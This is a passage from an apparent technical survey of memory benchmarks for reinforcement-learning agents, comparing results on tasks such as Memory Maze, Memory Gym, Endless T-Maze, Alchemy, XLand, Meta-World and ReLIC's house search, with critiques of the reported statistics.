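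ELMUR trained for that test in corridors of no more than 30 steps, so its million steps are a record for keeping a cue but don't show that it can learn from a distant reward. MemUP's 20,000 steps are much stronger evidence of learning over a long delay, although its task made learning easier because the agent could only move forward. Even random actions always led to the junction, so the memory could learn from random runs before the agent had a useful policy.

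In both experiments the agent saw the cue without having to look for it. *MATE* (2026) includes an active version of the T-Maze, where the cue is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back to see it before going down the corridor.

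## Tests that require storing more or replacing what was stored

The cue in a T-Maze is a single fact that stays true until the agent uses it. An agent navigating a building has to remember many facts at once, and some of them stop being true when things move. Researchers test these two demands separately. Memory Maze and the endless tasks of Memory Gym mostly require the agent to remember more. In Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes, the agent has little to remember, but what it stored a moment ago may now be wrong.

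### Memory Maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, wanted a test that requires remembering several facts at once and that a person can still do. The agent moves through a random 3D maze in first person. The rooms contain coloured objects, and the colour of the border around the image shows which one to find. Touching the right object earns a reward of 1, and the border then changes to the colour of the next target, chosen at random. Touching a wrong object has no effect. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, and each new episode has a new maze.

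Every episode lasts a fixed number of steps and the score is the number of targets the agent reaches, so an agent scores higher by reaching targets faster. An agent that remembers the maze can explore it once and then go straight back to each object when its colour comes up again, while an agent that forgets has to search for every target. Going straight back requires knowing where the objects are, how the rooms connect and where the agent itself is. Pasukonis and colleagues criticise DeepMind Lab, an older set of 3D tasks, because its skyline reveals the agent's position.

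| | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rooms | 3–4 | 4–6 | 5–6 | 9 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Oracle (knows the maze) | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, memory carried between training pieces | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
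| The same, also trained to predict object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

IMPALA trains a recurrent policy directly on rewards. Dreamer first learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and the rewards it will receive, and then trains its policy on runs that the model generates. Each agent trained for 100 million steps. The human scores come from one person, who played ten recorded episodes at each size and reached about three quarters of the oracle's score throughout. The player found the first few targets slowly and the rest much faster, which is good evidence that the score depends on memory.

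In the smallest maze, Dreamer beat the player. In the largest, the player reached a target every 59 steps on average, IMPALA every 226, and the better of the two ordinary versions of Dreamer every 714. The oracle needed about 46. (That is almost the "smallest" correlation horizon of 45 given earlier for this maze. The figure therefore looks like an average for an agent that knows the way, and some real dependencies will be shorter.)

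The agents had plenty of room for what they needed to store. A map of the largest maze takes 225 bits, one per cell to mark it as wall or floor, and the positions of the six objects take at most 8 bits each. This makes 273 bits, plus the agent's own position, and Dreamer's recurrent state holds 2,048 numbers. When Pasukonis and colleagues also trained Dreamer to predict where the objects were, its score in the largest maze rose from 5.6 to 14.7 (last row of the table). The network evidently had room for those positions, but ordinary training had not taught it to keep them. Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that a world model is trained to remember everything it sees, while IMPALA keeps only what helps it earn rewards, which would explain why IMPALA did better in the larger mazes.

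### Reading the map out of the memory

A score in the maze also depends on how well the agent steers. Pasukonis and colleagues therefore added an offline test in which the model learns from recordings instead of steering. They recorded a scripted agent taking 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps each through the smallest mazes, and another 30,000 through the largest. The model trains on the images and actions in these recordings. The researchers then freeze it and train a second network, the probe, to predict the wall layout or the object positions from the model's memory state. They score only the second half of each walk, when the model has had time to see the maze.

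In the small mazes, the probe recovered 94.0% of the wall layout from the best model, compared with 84.1% from a model without memory and 80.8% from always guessing the average map. In the large mazes, the best model reached 80.5% and the memoryless one 78.7%, so the memory contained almost nothing about the walls. The best model stored object positions better, with a squared error 64% lower than the memoryless model's in the small mazes and 40% lower in the large ones.

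Unlike in the bandit experiments of Kuo and colleagues, a probe of an untrained network recovered very little here, doing only marginally better than the average map. The 94% therefore reflects something the model had learned. The large-maze result is harder to judge, because even a network trained directly to output the map reached only 88.5%. Pasukonis and colleagues designed the scoring so that a perfect memory would get 100%, but the walks lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, a quarter of a normal episode in that maze, and may not have revealed all nine rooms.

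### The best scores since 2022

The highest scores so far come from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026). The paper compares three agents that all learn a world model but use different types of memory. DreamerV3 uses a GRU, TWISTER uses a transformer, and R2I uses a state-space model related to S4D, which came last in POPGym. The first three rows show scores after 100 million training steps, and the next two after 400 million.

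| Agent | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I, longer training | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, longer training, plus learning during the episode | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

Agents now beat the human player in every maze but the largest, where the best one reaches 80% of the player's score. Longer training alone doubled R2I's score there. The rest of the gain came from updating the weights during the test. At the start of each episode, the agent copies its trained weights. It saves everything it observes in a buffer, and at each step it trains the copy on data from both this buffer and old training episodes. When the episode ends, it discards the copy. In the largest maze, the advantage grew as the buffer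 filled, and by step 4,000 the agent was earning 53.7% more reward per step than without this procedure.

In a simplified 2D maze, R2I scored 171.6 normally, 171.7 with extra training on old episodes only, and 244.3 when that training included the current episode, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The method changes the agent's weights, so it isn't in-context learning, and it isn't a compact memory because the buffer keeps the entire episode. It is also slow. One episode in the largest maze took 39 minutes, although 4,000 steps at the game's four steps per second last less than 17 minutes.

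Comparing the 2D and 3D mazes also gives some idea of how much of the difficulty is visual. In the 2D maze, the agent sees the 3×3 cells around it from above, so a place always looks the same. With equal training in the largest maze, R2I reached 55% of the oracle's score in 2D and 23% in 3D, which suggests that recognising places from different angles was a large part of its problem. But TWISTER reached 23% in 2D and 26% in 3D, so the simpler view did not help the transformer.

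### Lists that grow until the agent fails

In the small mazes, several agents now perform so close to the oracle that the test can hardly distinguish them. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) avoids a fixed ceiling by using a task that grows. The task is modeled on the party game "I packed my bag", in which players recite an ever longer list until someone makes a mistake.

In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the agent stands on a 5×5 grid of tiles. The nine possible commands are to move to one of the eight neighbouring tiles or to stay put. In each round, the agent sees one new command and then has to perform the whole list from the beginning. The agent earns a reward of 0.1 for each command it performs correctly, and the first error ends the episode.

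Suppose the first three commands are "up", "left" and "stay". With the default settings, a new command is visible for three steps, followed by a pause of one step, and each command on the list then takes 24 steps to perform. Round 1 shows "up" and lasts 28 steps. Round 2 shows only "left", requires "up, left" and lasts 52. Round 3 begins at step 80 and shows only "stay". At step 84 the agent has to start on "up", which the game last displayed 82 steps earlier, at step 2. The agent has meanwhile performed "up" twice, so it can also rely on the memory of its own moves. Altogether, $N$ rounds last

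$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(4 + 24n) = 4N + 12N(N+1)$$

steps, so the length of the episode grows roughly with the square of the list.

Pleines and colleagues used PPO to train a GRU and Transformer-XL, a transformer that reads a sliding window of stored activations, and compared the two. The GRU performed an average of 120 commands before it failed, and the transformer performed 18. (Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.) These counts must include repetitions, because by the formula a list of 120 commands would take about 175,000 steps, and the GRU's reported episode length was 3,462. Since $1 + 2 + \dots + 15 = 120$, the GRU was remembering a list of about 15 commands, which takes 2,940 steps, reasonably close to the reported length. The transformer's list was four or five commands long.

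The GRU also outperformed the transformer on the other two endless tasks. In Endless Mystery Path, the agent follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off, so it has to remember the route and its mistakes. The GRU scored 2.65 and the transformer 2.02. In Endless Searing Spotlights, the agent collects coins in the dark while avoiding moving spotlights, and has to keep track of its own unseen position. The GRU collected about 20 coins and the transformer 6. This task is endless in a weaker sense, because the agent has to remember for longer without having to remember more.

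The ranking was reversed in the finite version of Mortar Mayhem, where the agent sees ten commands in a row and then performs them. The transformer managed all ten and the GRU about six, but the transformer managed only about two when training didn't also require it to reconstruct the images it saw. The GRU's memory can't have been full at six commands, because the same design held about 15 in the endless task. Pleines and colleagues point out that the endless task is easier to learn because it starts with a single command and becomes harder only as the agent improves.

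They varied the network size, learning rate and training signal to find out why the transformer fell so far behind, but the improvements were marginal and they left the cause open. One possible cause is that the first command had left the transformer's window, which covered 256 steps in these tasks. The game displayed that command at steps 0 to 2. In round 5, the agent starts on it at step 260, when the window reaches back only to step 4. A typical episode ended shortly afterwards, at step 288. The agent could still have copied its own moves from round 4, which were in the window, but it had apparently not learned to do that. Doubling the window would only postpone the problem to round 7.

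The group has already corrected one explanation of this kind. In the first *Memory Gym* paper, Pleines and colleagues found that the GRU agent did very badly in Searing Spotlights, and suspected that the moving lights disturbed recurrent memories. In the later paper, they rejected this explanation and traced the failure to a common PPO setting that rescales the estimates of how much better each action was than expected. In this task the estimates were tiny, so rescaling magnified them and made the weight updates far too large. With everything in the arena visible, the old settings gave a success rate of 43%, and turning off the rescaling alone raised it to 100%. A memoryless agent with the old settings had reached 96%, which is probably why the group suspected a problem with memory.

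### Endless T-Maze

What the agent learns about a maze's walls or a list of commands stays true for the whole episode, so a memory that only adds information can do well. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues test agents on tasks where they must discard old information. Endless T-Maze joins $n$ corridors in a chain. A cue on the first step of each corridor tells the agent which way to turn at its end, and only the newest cue matters. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The corridors either all have length $l$, or each has a random length between 1 and $l$.

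Adding corridors doesn't lengthen the delay, because the agent still has to remember each cue for only one corridor. But it has to get every turn right, so an agent that turns correctly 95% of the time would complete ten corridors in only 60% of episodes.

The table gives success rates for $l = 10$. GTrXL is a transformer with a memory of 100 steps. FFM (Fast and Forgetful Memory) stores traces that fade at fixed rates. SHM is the Stable Hadamard Memory of Le and colleagues, described earlier. All agents learned with PPO for 2 million steps.

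| Corridors | Guessing every turn | LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3, fixed length | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 5, fixed length | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 10, fixed length | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 1, varying length | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
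| 3, varying length | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5, varying length | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10, varying length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With corridors of up to five steps, the LSTM succeeded every time, whether the lengths were fixed or varied. FFM also succeeded every time when every corridor had five steps, but when the lengths varied, its success rate fell from 0.92 with one corridor to 0.43 with three and 0.03 with five.

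These scores are less reliable than they appear. Shchendrigin and colleagues report averages over ten training runs, but they give the LSTM's 0.69 a standard error of 0.31, and the standard error of ten scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.17. An error of 0.31 would fit three runs, two perfect and one that failed almost completely. The scores of zero are also odd, because an agent that forgot every cue but still reached the junctions and turned at random would complete three corridors one time in eight. FFM's 0.00 suggests that it had trouble with something besides the cue, such as when to turn.

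### Why keeping and replacing conflict

An agent whose memory can't change after its first entry would solve the classic T-Maze every time. So would one using ELMUR's slots if they never changed once full. In three chained corridors, the agent would get the first turn right but have to guess the other two, so it would succeed 25% of the time. With ten corridors, its success rate would drop to 0.2%.

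A memory that fades at a fixed rate can replace old cues, but it has to compromise. Suppose a single number $m$ stores the cue. A left cue adds 1, a right cue subtracts 1, and at every step the agent multiplies $m$ by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. If cues arrive $d$ steps apart, then just after a new one the older cues can contribute at most

$$\alpha^{d} + \alpha^{2d} + \alpha^{3d} + \dots = \frac{\alpha^{d}}{1-\alpha^{d}}.$$

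The newest cue is certain to determine the sign of $m$ only if this is less than 1, which means $\alpha^d < 1/2$. When cues always come ten steps apart, $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.93, and the cue keeps almost half its strength until the turn. When the gap varies from one to ten steps, several cues may come in quick succession, so $\alpha$ has to be below one half, which leaves less than a thousandth of the cue after ten steps. A fixed rate of forgetting therefore suits corridors of a fixed length much better than corridors of varying length. FFM has many traces with different rates, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly, but its results follow the same pattern.

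An LSTM avoids the compromise by choosing how much to forget at each step. It updates its stored values by the rule

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t,$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is the proposed new content, and the network computes the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$, both between 0 and 1, from its current input and previous output. In the corridor it can set $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, which preserves the cue. When a new cue appears, it can swap the two. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the LSTM with a plain recurrent network without gates, which succeeded in far fewer settings. A GRU, which has two gates instead of three, did better than the plain network but coped less well than the LSTM with corridor lengths it hadn't trained on.

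Gates can't fully explain the results, though. SHM's input-dependent factors allow it to erase an old cue when a new one arrives. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the lack of an explicit forgetting mechanism, but it seems more likely that training didn't teach it to erase old cues reliably.

The same conflict appears in navigation. Wang and colleagues, whose agent rewrites a fixed-size summary every 32 steps, ran their agents through a series of layouts in the Key-to-Door task without clearing the memory between layouts. A version of the agent without the summary found the door in 72% of the later layouts, while every agent with a long-term memory found it in fewer than half, apparently because old layouts misled them. But the version without the summary needed about 270 steps to find a door and couldn't repeat its success. The full agent averaged 9.4 doors per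 layout, compared with at most 1.9 for agents with any other memory. Most of its doors came from a minority of layouts, and its memory helped only when it updated correctly and otherwise hindered the agent.

### Color-Cubes

In Endless T-Maze, each new cue makes everything stored before it useless, so the agent can clear its whole memory. Color-Cubes is meant to require the agent to update some of its memory and keep the rest. Three cubes of different colours lie on a 5×5 grid, and the agent has to reach the cube of a given colour and interact with it, three times in a row with changing targets. It sees the colours at the start of each round, and then they disappear. At each step, there is a 30% chance that one of the non-target cubes jumps to a new position. At the medium level, the agent then sees all the positions and colours again. At the extreme level, it sees only the positions and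 has to work out from memory which cube moved.

Every agent scored zero at both levels. In a trivial version with one cube and one target, GTrXL, SHM and FFM succeeded every time, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, and the memoryless agent never did. Shchendrigin and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that these memories can't handle tasks that require more than simple forgetting.

The zeros are weak evidence for that. The target cube never jumps while it is the target, and according to the task description, the agent sees the cubes again after each success. At the medium level, an agent could therefore ignore the other cubes and remember only where the current target is, which would reduce the task to little more than a series of short recall problems. Storing three positions on 25 cells also takes less than 14 bits. Unlike the MIKASA-Robo study, the comparison included no agent that could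 see everything all the time, so the agents may have failed because they didn't learn to move and interact correctly three times in a row within 2 million training steps.

### Would the recurrent advantage survive?

In the endless and rewriting tests, recurrent networks with gates beat transformers by a wide margin, but this probably doesn't reflect a general weakness of transformers. In Endless T-Maze, GTrXL did no better than chance with a single five-step corridor, which requires no rewriting, even though the cue was well inside its window. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL trains unstably when rewards are rare. Its other results with five-step corridors support this, since it completed 17% of episodes with three corridors and 61% of episodes with ten. If replacing cues were the obstacle, ten corridors should have been harder.

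Endless T-Maze doesn't test rewriting in a transformer whose context window covers the whole episode, because the transformer can solve the task by attending to the newest cue and ignoring the others, without overwriting anything.

The models in *Memory Gym* were also small, with 2.8 million weights in the transformer and 4.05 million in the GRU. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained each of their agents for less than a hundredth of the roughly 300 million steps that the *Memory Gym* GRU needed to reach 120 commands. Neither comparison shows how well a much larger transformer, or one pretrained on other data, would perform.

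Memory Maze gives some evidence about other kinds of training, and the recurrent advantage disappears there as the mazes grow. With equal training, DreamerV3's GRU beat TWISTER's transformer in the smallest maze but scored about a quarter as much in the largest. Yet IMPALA, whose memory is also recurrent, scored three times as much as DreamerV3 in the largest maze. When agents learned during the episode, the gap between the best and worst of the three memories in the study by Burchi and colleagues shrank from a factor of 3.7 to 1.3 in the largest 2D maze, and the transformer almost caught up with the state-space model, at 240.1 against 244.3. A fair test of rewriting would have to start with agents that have all mastered the single corridor, and only then add more.

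## Tests that last for many episodes of the same task

Memory Maze and Endless T-Maze test memory within a single episode. Researchers can turn almost any task into a test across episodes by hiding something that stays the same throughout a trial of several episodes, such as the position of a goal or the rules of a game. The agent keeps its memory between episodes, and the researchers compare its scores in later episodes with its score in the first.

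If the score rises while the weights stay frozen and the episodes are equally hard, memory must be responsible, because an agent that forgot everything at each reset would have the same average score in every episode. The rise can still exaggerate what the agent gained, because an agent that explores in its first episode gives up some reward and starts with a lower score than it could have had. Researchers can check for this by training another agent on single episodes and comparing its score with the first agent's first-episode score.

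A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the agent may have worked out the task at once or learned nothing. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues' agent, succeeded every time in its first episode on two robot-arm tasks, reaching and pushing, so it had no room to improve. On another robot-arm task, the paper's own agent, HyperX, averaged a 44.5% success rate. Nine of its 20 training runs learned something, usually reaching near-perfect success from the first episode, and the other 11 learned nothing. Averaging those runs would produce a flat curve at a success rate that hardly any single run was near. Interpreting a flat curve therefore requires the results of each run and the score of an agent that knows the task from the start.

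### Alchemy

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a 3D game in which the agent has to discover hidden rules. The agent stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent scores by dropping stones into the cauldron.

The "chemistry", which determines what each potion does and what each kind of stone is worth, stays the same for ten episodes of 60 seconds and then changes. (The paper calls each episode a "trial" and the set of ten an "episode", the reverse of the usage here.) Based on the published training figures, an episode lasts about 450 steps and a trial about 4,500. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, so identifying one takes just over 17 bits. Some regularities hold in all of them. For example, red and green potions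 always have opposite effects, so an agent that has tried one can predict what the other does.

| Player | Average score per trial |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which infers it by Bayes' rule | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, an agent with a transformer | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version of the game | 155.4 |
| Random potions until a stone is worth 15 | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, an agent with an LSTM | 140.2 |

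Both trained agents scored about as well as a player that picks potions at random. V-MPO did no better in a symbolic version, where it receives a list of the stones and potions and doesn't have to move around, so vision and movement weren't the main obstacle. It also used as many potions in the tenth episode as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer as it learned. An ideal observer watching V-MPO's random dipping could have ruled out most of the possible chemistries, so the agent had the evidence but failed to use it.

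Wang and colleagues then gave V-MPO the ideal observer's list of chemistries that were still possible. In the symbolic game, its score rose sharply, and it began to use fewer potions as the trial went on. In another experiment, they trained the network to report which stones and potions were on the table, as well as to earn reward. Its score in the symbolic game then approached the ideal observer's, without any extra information at test time. As with Dreamer and the object positions in Memory Maze, the network had the capacity to hold the information, but training on reward alone had not taught it to do so.

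Wang and colleagues describe the result as a failure of meta-learning. That seems right, but the result tells us little about memory across resets. The ideal observer scores only about 4 points less than the oracle, so a player loses about 4 points by having to discover the chemistry once. An ideal player that forgot the chemistry at every reset would lose those points up to ten times and still score about 247. This estimate is rough because each of the two averages has a standard error of about 1.5. By this estimate, most of the gap between V-MPO and the ideal observer comes from what happens within single episodes. Wang and colleagues note that one episode is usually enough to narrow down the chemistry, but they do not report a version of the agent that loses its memory between episodes.

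Planning seems to help with the part that was hard for V-MPO. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the symbolic game with an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead.

### XLand and the AdA agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extends Alchemy's idea of hidden rules to a much larger and more varied set of tasks. Its 3D world, XLand 2.0, has rules such as "when the yellow sphere is near the black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears". The agent sees its goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects destroys them, which can make the goal unreachable, so the agent has to wait for the next episode to try something else.

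An episode lasts 75 to 300 steps. The team trained its agent, AdA, on trials of one to six episodes and tested it on trials of up to 13. AdA did better with more episodes on over 80% of the test tasks, and the largest gain came between the first episode and the second. In the first episode, AdA matched the score of an agent trained only on single episodes, so its later improvement didn't come from a worse start. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as those of human players, although the humans reported lag, which may have held them back. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is very rare in XLand.

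AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, which did much worse than a GRU in Memory Gym but better here. An agent of the same total size with a GRU failed to adapt, though adding attention over 64 stored activations to the GRU closed most of the gap. AdA's transformer was also far larger, with 169 million weights against 2.8 million in Memory Gym, and AdA was trained for 100 billion steps. This supports the suspicion that the transformers in the endless tasks did worse because of how they were trained.

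The team also varied the length of the transformer's memory, storing between 100 and 700 past steps in each of six layers. Information can also move back through the layers, so in theory the memory reaches six times as far. Five episodes take at most 1,500 steps, but scores after the fifth were still rising as the theoretical reach grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200. These agents could read only 300 to 700 steps directly, so a longer memory let them read more of the earlier episodes directly. The team concludes that the agent can use stored steps more easily than information that has passed through several layers.

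Agents trained on up to six episodes per trial stopped improving after 13. The Adaptive Agents Team raised the training maximum to 24 and used a GRU to summarise the recent past at every step, so that the transformer could keep one step in four and reach four times as far back. With both changes, the agent kept adapting in trials that lasted over 30 minutes. Training on more episodes helped most. A longer memory did not help without longer training trials, because the agent had never learned to use it.

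The team takes this as evidence that AdA combines knowledge from many episodes rather than just adjusting what it did in the last one. That is plausible, but longer training trials could also have taught the agent to explore better. Deleting everything except the latest episode from a trained agent's memory would be a more direct test.

Another experiment comes close to the cleaner design suggested earlier, in which the agent's exploration can't affect the result. A teacher trained on the test tasks played the first episode while AdA received the observations. AdA then did better than it did without the demonstration, but worse than the teacher. Its memory already held a full solution, so a failure to find one can't explain the gap.

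### Meta-World and its held-out families

Meta-World changes what a simulated robot arm has to do, whereas Alchemy and XLand change the rules of a game. It has 50 families of tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing a door, and the positions of objects and goals vary within each family. The ML1 test uses a single family with a hidden goal. ML10 and ML45 have 10 and 45 training families, and researchers then test the agent on five new families (*Meta-World+*, 2025). *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) adds that the agent is not told which family it faces and has to identify it from experience.

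ML1 no longer separates good agents. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports success rates for RL² of 100% on reaching, 96% on pushing and 98% on picking up and placing an object. The paper's own best agent scored 100% on all three. It is a transformer that learns from recordings of an ordinary learning algorithm's progress and plans by predicting the results of its own actions.

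That agent also shows how far an agent can improve with a short memory. Its context holds ten episodes of 500 steps, but the test runs for up to 200,000 steps, or 400 episodes, so for most of the run it can't read its early attempts. It can presumably still improve because its latest episodes show how well it now performs, and it has learned to improve from that level. Its recent behaviour preserves its progress, just as the agent's behaviour preserved the commands in Endless Mortar Mayhem.

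The held-out families are much harder. In the original study, *Meta-World* (2019), RL² was best on the training families of both ML10 and ML45, and on the held-out families of ML45. The best method on the held-out families of ML10 was MAML, which learns a set of starting weights and adapts them by gradient steps. Rankings still depend heavily on the family. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranked seven methods on ML10 throughout training. Its own method had the best average rank on closing a door (1.5), RL² on opening a drawer (1.6) and a transformer called ECET on pulling a lever (1.7). ML10 has only five test families, so one family can move the average success rate by 20 percentage points.

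An agent in ML10 or ML45 doesn't have to remember much from one episode to the next. It can see the goal, and because the objects and goal may move between episodes, little persists except the task family. An agent that recognises the family within a few steps of each episode could succeed without remembering earlier episodes.

### METTA

METTA, the agent that Najar and colleagues tested in PointMaze, succeeded more than 50% of the time on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45. They trained it on trials of five episodes and tested it on trials of 25 episodes, or 12,500 steps. The baselines were RL², MAML, VariBAD, PEARL (which, like VariBAD, infers a description of the task) and the transformers TrMRL, ECET and AMAGO. METTA led by up to about 40 percentage points. Every method had the same number of environment steps and used the default settings from its own code, so some baselines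 might do better with more training or tuning.

The small model that METTA trains during each episode is a network $f$ with parameters $\mathcal{M}$. The agent turns each input into three vectors: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It then trains $f$ to return the value when given the key, by taking one gradient step on the squared error:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2$$

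To read the memory, the agent computes $f_{\mathcal{M}_t}(q_t)$. The slow training determines the step size $\eta_t$ and the rules that produce the three vectors. It passes error signals through these small updates, so the agent learns what is worth writing to memory.

METTA saves the memory's last output as a summary of the episode. In later episodes, it uses attention to combine the saved summaries with what it has learned in the current episode.

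The researchers also trained versions of METTA without the summaries. On the held-out families of ML10, these versions succeeded around 30% of the time, so memory across episodes raised success by at least 20 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect for a test where the agent sees the goal. In PointMaze, where the only reward is at the goal, the version without summaries had almost no success on unseen tasks for the first half million training steps, while the full version began to improve much earlier.

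A simpler alternative to choosing among the summaries by attention is to keep a running average of them, in which each new episode halves the weight of all earlier ones. By the tenth episode, the first has a weight of only 1/512. Najar and colleagues found that this version was competitive in several tests on unseen tasks, although it was less stable on PointMaze. Where it was competitive, the agent seems to need little information from more than a few episodes back.

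To see how the agents searched in PointMaze, the researchers also measured overlap, which is the number of maze cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes divided by the number visited in either.

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |

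TrMRL's overlap of 1.000 is the score an agent would get if its memory of earlier episodes had no effect on its actions. During the test, agents always take the average action of their policy, without any randomness, and every episode in a trial starts from the same place, so such an agent would follow exactly the same path each time. Overlap can therefore be used to detect missing memory even when the agent never finds a reward. It is less useful for comparing agents that do remember, because an agent that has already found the goal should repeat its path. METTA's 0.792 probably reflects both new searches and successful returns to the goal.

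### ReLIC and object search in a house

PointMaze has the same goal in every episode, but *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test in which the goal changes and the place stays the same. The test puts a simulated robot with a camera in a house it has never seen, with about 22 small objects of 20 types, such as bowls and apples. In each episode, the robot starts at a random point and has up to 500 steps to find an object of a given type. The researchers place the objects at random, so the robot can't rely on general knowledge such as where people keep their bowls. The objects and furniture then stay where they are for the whole trial.

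An agent that remembers the house can use something it noticed while looking for something else. This demands more of its memory than returning to a goal that has already been rewarded, because the agent has to store an object's position before it knows it will need it. After 19 episodes with other targets, ReLIC could reliably find types of object that had not yet been a target.

In the main comparison, ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% in the first episode to 43% after 15 episodes. It also took more direct routes, and a score that multiplies success by path efficiency rose from 0.07 to 0.188.

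Two controls show that ReLIC's gain comes from attention across episodes and that the agent didn't sacrifice its first episode to get it. One control had the same network and training as ReLIC but could attend only to the current episode, and the other was a transformer trained on single episodes. Both started at about 20%, close to ReLIC, and neither improved. RL² and a Transformer-XL could keep their memories between episodes, but they started at about 10% and did not improve, and RL² got worse as the trial went on.

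ReLIC is an ordinary transformer with two changes. The first, called partial updates, lets it learn more often. PPO normally alternates between collecting a stretch of experience and updating the weights. If each stretch has to cover a long trial, updates are rare. Elawady and colleagues estimate that an agent that updated only every 4,096 steps would take about 6 billion steps to make as many updates as a typical navigation agent needs. ReLIC instead updates every 256 steps while the trial is still running. At each of these updates it reprocesses everything since the start of the trial with its current weights, but it learns only from its latest 256 decisions. When it reaches 4,096 steps, it makes one update on all of them and starts a new trial.

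The second change, Sink-KV, concerns attention. In ordinary attention, the weights on the stored steps always add up to 1, so the network has to draw on something even when no stored step is useful. A robot that has just entered an unknown house has thousands of nearly identical images in its memory and little reason to use any of them. Sink-KV adds a learned entry, the sink, which competes with the stored steps. If step $i$ matches the current query with a score of $s_i$ and the sink matches it with a score of $s_0$, the weight on step $i$ becomes

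$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

In the house tests, the sink contributed nothing to the output, so any weight it took only reduced the contribution of the stored steps. For example, if 4,096 steps all score 0, ordinary attention averages them, but a sink with a score of 13 takes 99% of the weight, so the steps add very little to the output.

In smaller houses, where every method does better, removing partial updates lowered success in the first episode by 40% and reduced the gain over a trial from 25% to 5%. After 200 million training steps, the agent succeeded 90% of the time with a sink and less than 40% of the time without one. The sink mattered much less in a simple grid world, probably because the observations there contain little irrelevant information.

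ReLIC also shuffles the earlier episodes in its memory during training, and final success was 3% lower without shuffling. The order in which the robot learned about the house doesn't matter, because the house doesn't change. Beck and colleagues likewise designed their summaries so that they don't depend on order.

The agent coped with much longer trials than it had trained on. The researchers tested a version trained for a billion steps, with a context of about 4,000 steps, on 32,000 steps, or about 80 episodes. Its success rate stayed above 50% after 20 episodes and rose to over 55%. The researchers then trained an agent with a context of 64,000 steps, and it continued to improve over 175 episodes.

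These are the longest contexts in the tests described here, but the results don't show that the agent needed that much context. Most of the improvement at 32,000 steps came in the first quarter of the trial. In a house with about 22 objects, there may be little left to learn after that, and the robot sees many of the same rooms in every episode. Cutting the window to the last 8,000 steps during the same long trial would show whether the older steps still matter.

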